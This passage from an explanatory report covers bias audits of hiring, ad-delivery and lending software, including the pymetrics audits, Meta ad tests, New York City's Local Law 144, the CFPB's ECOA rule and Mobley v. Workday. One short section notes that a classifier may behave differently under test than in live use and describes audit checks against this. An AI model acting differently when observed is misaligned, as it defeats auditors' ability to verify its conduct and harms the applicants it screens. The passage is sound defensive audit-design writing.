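Researchers at pymetrics had earlier found no gaps that would prompt scrutiny under the US standard, but they had pooled the applications. Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the average.

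Pooling can hide a gap even if no position favours Black applicants. It is enough for them to apply more often to the positions with high recommendation rates, as in this invented example:

| Position | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 800 | 60% | 200 | 60% |
| Finance | 200 | 30% | 800 | 50% |
| Both pooled | 1,000 | 54% | 1,000 | 52% |

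Black applicants do slightly better in the pooled figures, although the finance model has an impact ratio of 0.60.

In the pymetrics data, averaging results across similar jobs still hid positions that failed. Bommasani and colleagues calculated average impact ratios for each broad occupation, and only architecture and engineering had an average below 0.8 for any group. A vendor audit should therefore report how many positions fail as well as the average.

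When positions are tested separately, many have too few applicants for even a large gap to be statistically significant. Such a position would not count as having adverse impact, but the data would not show that it has none.

### What the missing race data could change

Only 40.2 percent of applicants in the pymetrics records had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown.

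That is probably right about the number of people affected, but the missing data could move an individual impact ratio in either direction. Suppose a model recommends 65 percent of White applicants to a position. Of 500 Black applicants, 200 report their race, and the model recommends half of those 200, which gives an impact ratio of 0.77. If it recommended 60 percent of the other 300, the true ratio would be 0.86 and the position would pass, but if it recommended 40 percent, the true ratio would be 0.68.

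Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and the company has said that more than 75 percent of players completed its optional survey. Much of the missing data may therefore come from employers that didn't allow the question rather than from applicants who chose not to answer it. If so, the findings mainly describe employers that allowed the question, and those employers may have been more careful about discrimination than the rest.

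### The earlier audit of pymetrics

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes an audit of pymetrics' software from the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

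Wilson and colleagues examined pymetrics' source code and seven completed client projects, including the data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to produce a biased model by manipulating the data a client would supply, but the software either corrected the bias or reported that the model had failed. The software did not stop employees from releasing an untested model. However, the employee who built a model had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second employee had to review the checklist and the work before release. Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

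This is consistent with the later study, because the two examined different groups of people. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group. Bommasani and colleagues studied the people who applied. A model can recommend Black and White members of the reference group at similar rates and still produce a gap among applicants to a particular job, because those applicants may play the games differently from the reference group.

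Wilson and colleagues recognised that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. They considered pymetrics' later checks on deployed models a reasonable safeguard, but had agreed not to audit those checks. Their contract also ruled out questioning the choice of the four-fifths rule or testing combinations of race and sex. The audit is good evidence that the company had built the test it described, but it provides little evidence of whether the test worked in use.

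### Paired advertisements

Companies such as Meta rarely let outsiders see their decision records, but anyone can buy an ad. The advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time a user could see an ad, the software runs an auction based on each advertiser's bid and how likely the user is to respond.

If mostly men see a job advertisement, the software may have favoured men. But the advertiser may also have chosen a mostly male audience, more men may have been online, or other advertisers may have paid more to reach women. To separate the software's effect from these other causes, an auditor can run a pair of advertisements at the same time, with the same audience and budget, and compare who sees each one. Market conditions and the choice of audience then affect both advertisements equally.

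*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs that required similar qualifications but had workforces with different gender makeups, so that qualifications could not explain a difference in who saw the ads. One pair advertised delivery work at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. The study found a gender difference in who saw the ads on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

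Measuring race is harder because Meta does not report it. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) inferred it from location. They used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build audiences of 15,000 Black people from one set of areas and 15,000 White people from another. They could then tell viewers' race from Meta's reports of where people saw an advertisement. They repeated each test with the areas reversed, so that location itself could not explain the result.

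The team paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14 percent at public ones. The advertisements in each pair had the same wording apart from the college's name, and their pictures showed only a campus or logo. In all six tests with these pictures, Black people made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college's advertisement, and the difference was statistically significant in five. When the team used pictures of students from the colleges' own advertising, the difference was significant for all three pairs. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, the gap was 7 percentage points in one test with campus or logo pictures and 11 in one with student pictures.

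If the audience for each advertisement had been 60 percent Black, this would not have been evidence against Meta's software, because fewer White people may have been online. That can't explain a difference between the two audiences, but the difference doesn't show why the software treated the advertisements differently. The team had asked Meta to maximise visits to the colleges' websites, so the software may have predicted that Black users were more likely to click on the for-profit college's advertisement. In that case, the advertiser's goal would have contributed to the gap.

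Few states publish voters' race, so auditors in other states may have to estimate it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, warn that errors in these estimates can hide a real difference. Suppose Black people make up 60 percent of those who see one advertisement and 50 percent of those who see another. If one in five people of each race has the wrong label, the measured shares are 56 and 50 percent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

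### Outside tests and the company's own figures

Earlier paired audits of housing and job advertisements helped bring about a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice. Meta agreed to bring the racial and gender mix of each housing advertisement's viewers closer to that of the people eligible to see it. An outside reviewer checks compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies summary figures every four months. The reviewer repeats Meta's calculations without running any advertisements, so it can do little to check whether the figures are accurate.

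Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's new system. The system brought the mix closer to the target, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement's measure could not detect this because it counts how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. If the target were equal numbers of showings to men and women, showing an advertisement once each to 500 men and twice each to 250 women would meet it.

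Test advertisements have also supported a complaint in the Netherlands. The campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, using gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had confirmed that Meta discriminates by sex when showing job advertisements.

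### Obstacles for outside auditors

A company's terms of service may forbid false accounts or automated queries, which are often the only practical way to run an audit without its help. The company can close the auditor's account partway through, and the risk of a lawsuit may discourage researchers from starting.

Query limits also restrict what an auditor can detect. Finding a 1-point gap in the earlier worked example took nearly 8,000 résumés, each submitted under two names, or about 16,000 queries. At 500 queries a day, that would take about a month, during which the company might change the system without telling anyone.

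If the system is updated during the audit, the result may be an average of two different versions, even if the auditor submits the names in random order. The auditor can check for updates by resubmitting the same 200 applications every day. If more decisions change overnight than normal random variation would explain, the system has probably changed, and the auditor should report the periods before and after separately. This check won't detect an update that affects only kinds of application missing from the 200.

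### Checking that the audit covers the live system

A classifier may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use. One safeguard is to sample the real applications that pass through the system. The auditor, not the company, should choose the sample at random from the complete log. The auditor can then rerun each application under another name on a separate copy of the classifier, which keeps the test realistic without affecting anyone's chances.

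Unannounced queries can test the live system. If an employer cooperates, an auditor could add fictitious applications to the employer's normal flow over several weeks. These should have the same format as real applications and be removed after scoring so that they don't take up interview places. In the 2020 audit, Wilson and colleagues told pymetrics which product they would examine but kept their tests secret.

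The auditor also needs evidence that the system being audited is the one making decisions. Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics had acted in good faith, and watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the process matched the code they had studied. A stronger check is to run inputs from the live system's log through the audited copy and compare the results with the logged decisions. If the copy differs from the live system in 1 percent of cases, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one mismatch. The check works well for pymetrics, whose models always give the same score to the same game results. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor has to check whether there are more mismatches than repeated runs of the same model would produce.

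A company can also publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file almost certainly changes the code, so an auditor can use the hash to confirm that the copy matches the version the company committed to. The hash has to cover the instructions, filters and thresholds as well as the model. Even then, it doesn't show which version the company's servers are running, but cryptographic proofs can show that a particular output came from the committed version without revealing the model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) cites work on fairness audits that keep the model private and do not require trust in its owner.

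## What discrimination law asks an audit to show

A name-swap result is mainly relevant to disparate treatment, and a gap in selection rates to disparate impact, but neither proves a legal claim by itself.

A disparate treatment claim requires intent, which an audit usually doesn't show. A name-swap test can show that a screener marks down Black names, but not that anyone at the employer or vendor wanted it to. An applicant would have to find evidence of intent elsewhere, such as in emails about how staff configured the tool. An employer that keeps using a screener after an audit finds that it responds to names is in a weaker position, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The judge in the suit against Workday let a disparate impact claim proceed but rejected claims that the company intended its tools to discriminate, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job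 Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting.

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, but the applicant has to connect the gap in selection rates to a specific practice. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written test that excluded them at a higher rate than white candidates, even though the employer's final promotions favoured Black candidates. An audit of a multi-stage hiring process should therefore report each group's selection rate at each stage.

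### Job-relatedness and less discriminatory alternatives

Once applicants show that a practice causes a gap, Title VII requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

To show that a screener is job-related, an employer can compare applicants' scores with how well they later did the work. It also has to justify the cut-off. Suppose an employer raised its cut-off from 60 to 70 last year. Among people it had already hired, 80 percent of those who scored in the 60s did the job well, compared with 81 percent of those who scored in the 70s. If the higher cut-off lowered the impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.70, returning to 60 is an obvious alternative. The employer might object that it would have to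 interview more people, and a court would then have to decide how much that matters.

Applicants must identify an alternative, but they seldom have the training data needed to build one, so they may need a court to order the vendor to hand over the data.

The rules for age are easier on employers. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over, and an employer can defeat an impact claim by showing that the gap came from a reasonable factor other than age. The employer doesn't have to show that a less harmful method was unavailable.

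Business necessity is not a defence to disparate treatment, so an employer can't justify marking down Black names by showing that this makes its predictions more accurate. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

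New York City's AI hiring law applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an applicant's experience can therefore fall outside the law, even if applicants with low scores rarely get interviews. Consumer Reports notes in *New Research* that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

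Covered employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. They must also publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the figures that the law requires. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, and calculates impact ratios from those shares.

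Comparing groups at the median can miss a gap at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 140 highest scorers and 100 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.40.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require a name-swap test or any evidence that the tool identifies good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would produce ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. The audits cover only race and sex, so they wouldn't address the age claim against Workday. Industry lobbying partly explains the omission of age, disability and pregnancy and the law's definition of a covered tool, according to research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick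 and colleagues cite.

Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They call the absence of a published audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that its tool isn't covered. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of which were above 0.8. These ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general, since employers with poor results have an incentive to decide the law doesn't apply to them. About a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

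By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Finding and processing them took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The reports covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent used applicant tracking software. That software doesn't always include a tool covered by the law, so the comparison can't show how many companies failed to comply.

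The published figures were often incomplete too. Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants whose race or sex was unknown and found that many tools could then fail the four-fifths rule. They also criticised audits that used test data instead of data from real applicants, or that pooled data without explaining how. In the pymetrics records, similar pooling had hidden adverse impact in individual positions.

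The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also called the city's 311 line with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures for handling complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

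### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order changes what federal agencies pursue, but it can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring their own disparate impact claims wherever a statute allows them.

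The order has had a larger effect on credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test". Under that test, a neutral lending practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the new rule, ECOA doesn't allow disparate impact claims.

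The rule still prohibits some proxies. A lender may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy if someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. A bank that excluded certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers would break this rule. A model that learned from past loans to penalise the same postcodes might not break it, if nobody had intended that result. The methods described earlier for detecting proxies can show that a model uses postcode in place of race, but they can't distinguish these two cases. An auditor would also need evidence of what the people who built or approved the model intended.

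Several industry groups asked the CFPB whether lenders could continue to use methods such as BISG to estimate applicants' race when checking their own compliance. The bureau declined to add guidance to the regulation, saying the answer would be too detailed. It also left courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone can support a claim of disparate treatment.

The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. Title VII and the ADEA refer to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act refers to making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases as a sign that Congress was concerned with effects. ECOA has no similar phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The bureau also argues that impact liability discourages lenders from trying new ways to expand credit and pushes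 them to consider race when designing policies, which could violate the Constitution.

Most commenters opposed the proposal. They pointed to a 1976 Senate report that cited *Griggs* and said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also argued that the Supreme Court has allowed impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that, like ECOA, has no wording about effects. The bureau replies that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that ECOA has no equivalent.

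That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on impact claims under ECOA and the bureau acknowledges that courts have the final say on what a statute means. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

Critics also object that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The bureau answers that disparate treatment claims will still cover proxies and pretexts, and that any remaining gap in protection is Congress's choice. This answers the legal objection better than it addresses the practical problem of proving intent, because a lender that never examines its model will have few records showing that anyone intended to discriminate, whatever the model does.

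The main federal statutes now stand as follows.

| Statute | What it covers | Disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment decisions involving race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Yes |
| ADEA | Employment decisions involving age | Yes, unless the gap came from a reasonable factor other than age |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | Yes |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability, including in employment | Yes for employment, because the text refers to effects |
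| ECOA | All types of credit | No under the 2026 rule, but the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes | No, under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |

A gap in approval rates can therefore still support a federal claim about mortgages, but under the new rule the same gap would not support one about credit cards.

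State law may also fill part of the gap that federal agencies have left. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment and require employers to give notice when they use AI. The amendments cover AI that has a discriminatory effect and specifically forbid using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The Workday case in California includes claims under state law.

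### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring tools and was rejected every time. On September 14, 2026, he and the other plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent everyone affected in a class action over alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the existing group of more than 15,000 people pursuing the age claim. Judge Lin has not decided whether the tools discriminate, and has scheduled a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027.

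In June 2026, the judge allowed claims against Workday under California law to proceed because the company has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a position, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the objections in Workday's two November filings. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, the plaintiffs may have trouble showing that a common practice harmed them all.

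The two sides also disagree about whether the tools scored the plaintiffs. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs point out that some rejections arrived within hours, and they question whether a person reviewed those applications. A quick rejection could come from automated scoring, but it could also come from a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. Logs showing which features processed each application would be much better evidence.

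The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it could learn to favour people who resemble current staff. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether listing the college helped or hurt his applications. Karvonen and Marks found that some language models favoured applicants with a Morehouse affiliation.

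Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says the expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over did not include ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate whether the tools recommended older applicants less often. The plaintiffs would need to get them from another source, such as dates of birth held by employers, or estimate them from graduation years.

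Finally, Workday argues that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants will report rejections whether or not a tool discriminates. According to figures the plaintiffs cite from a Workday witness, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A more informative test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. If the impact ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.70 while similar employers without the feature saw no change, the feature would be a likely cause.

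### Bias testing in the European Union

European Union equality law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or triages emergency patients.

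Developers must examine the data they use to train and test such a system for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't prescribe a name-swap test or a minimum impact ratio.

To look for bias, developers may need to know people's ethnic origin, religion or health, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act allows them to use such data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, limit who can see it, not pass it to anyone else, and record why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not specially restricted, so a developer can usually test for gaps between men and women without relying on this exception.

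The 2024 Act set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for these kinds of systems to as late as December 2, 2027. It also proposed allowing developers and users of other AI systems to process sensitive data for the same purpose. A company should check the text now in force before relying on the original date or conditions.
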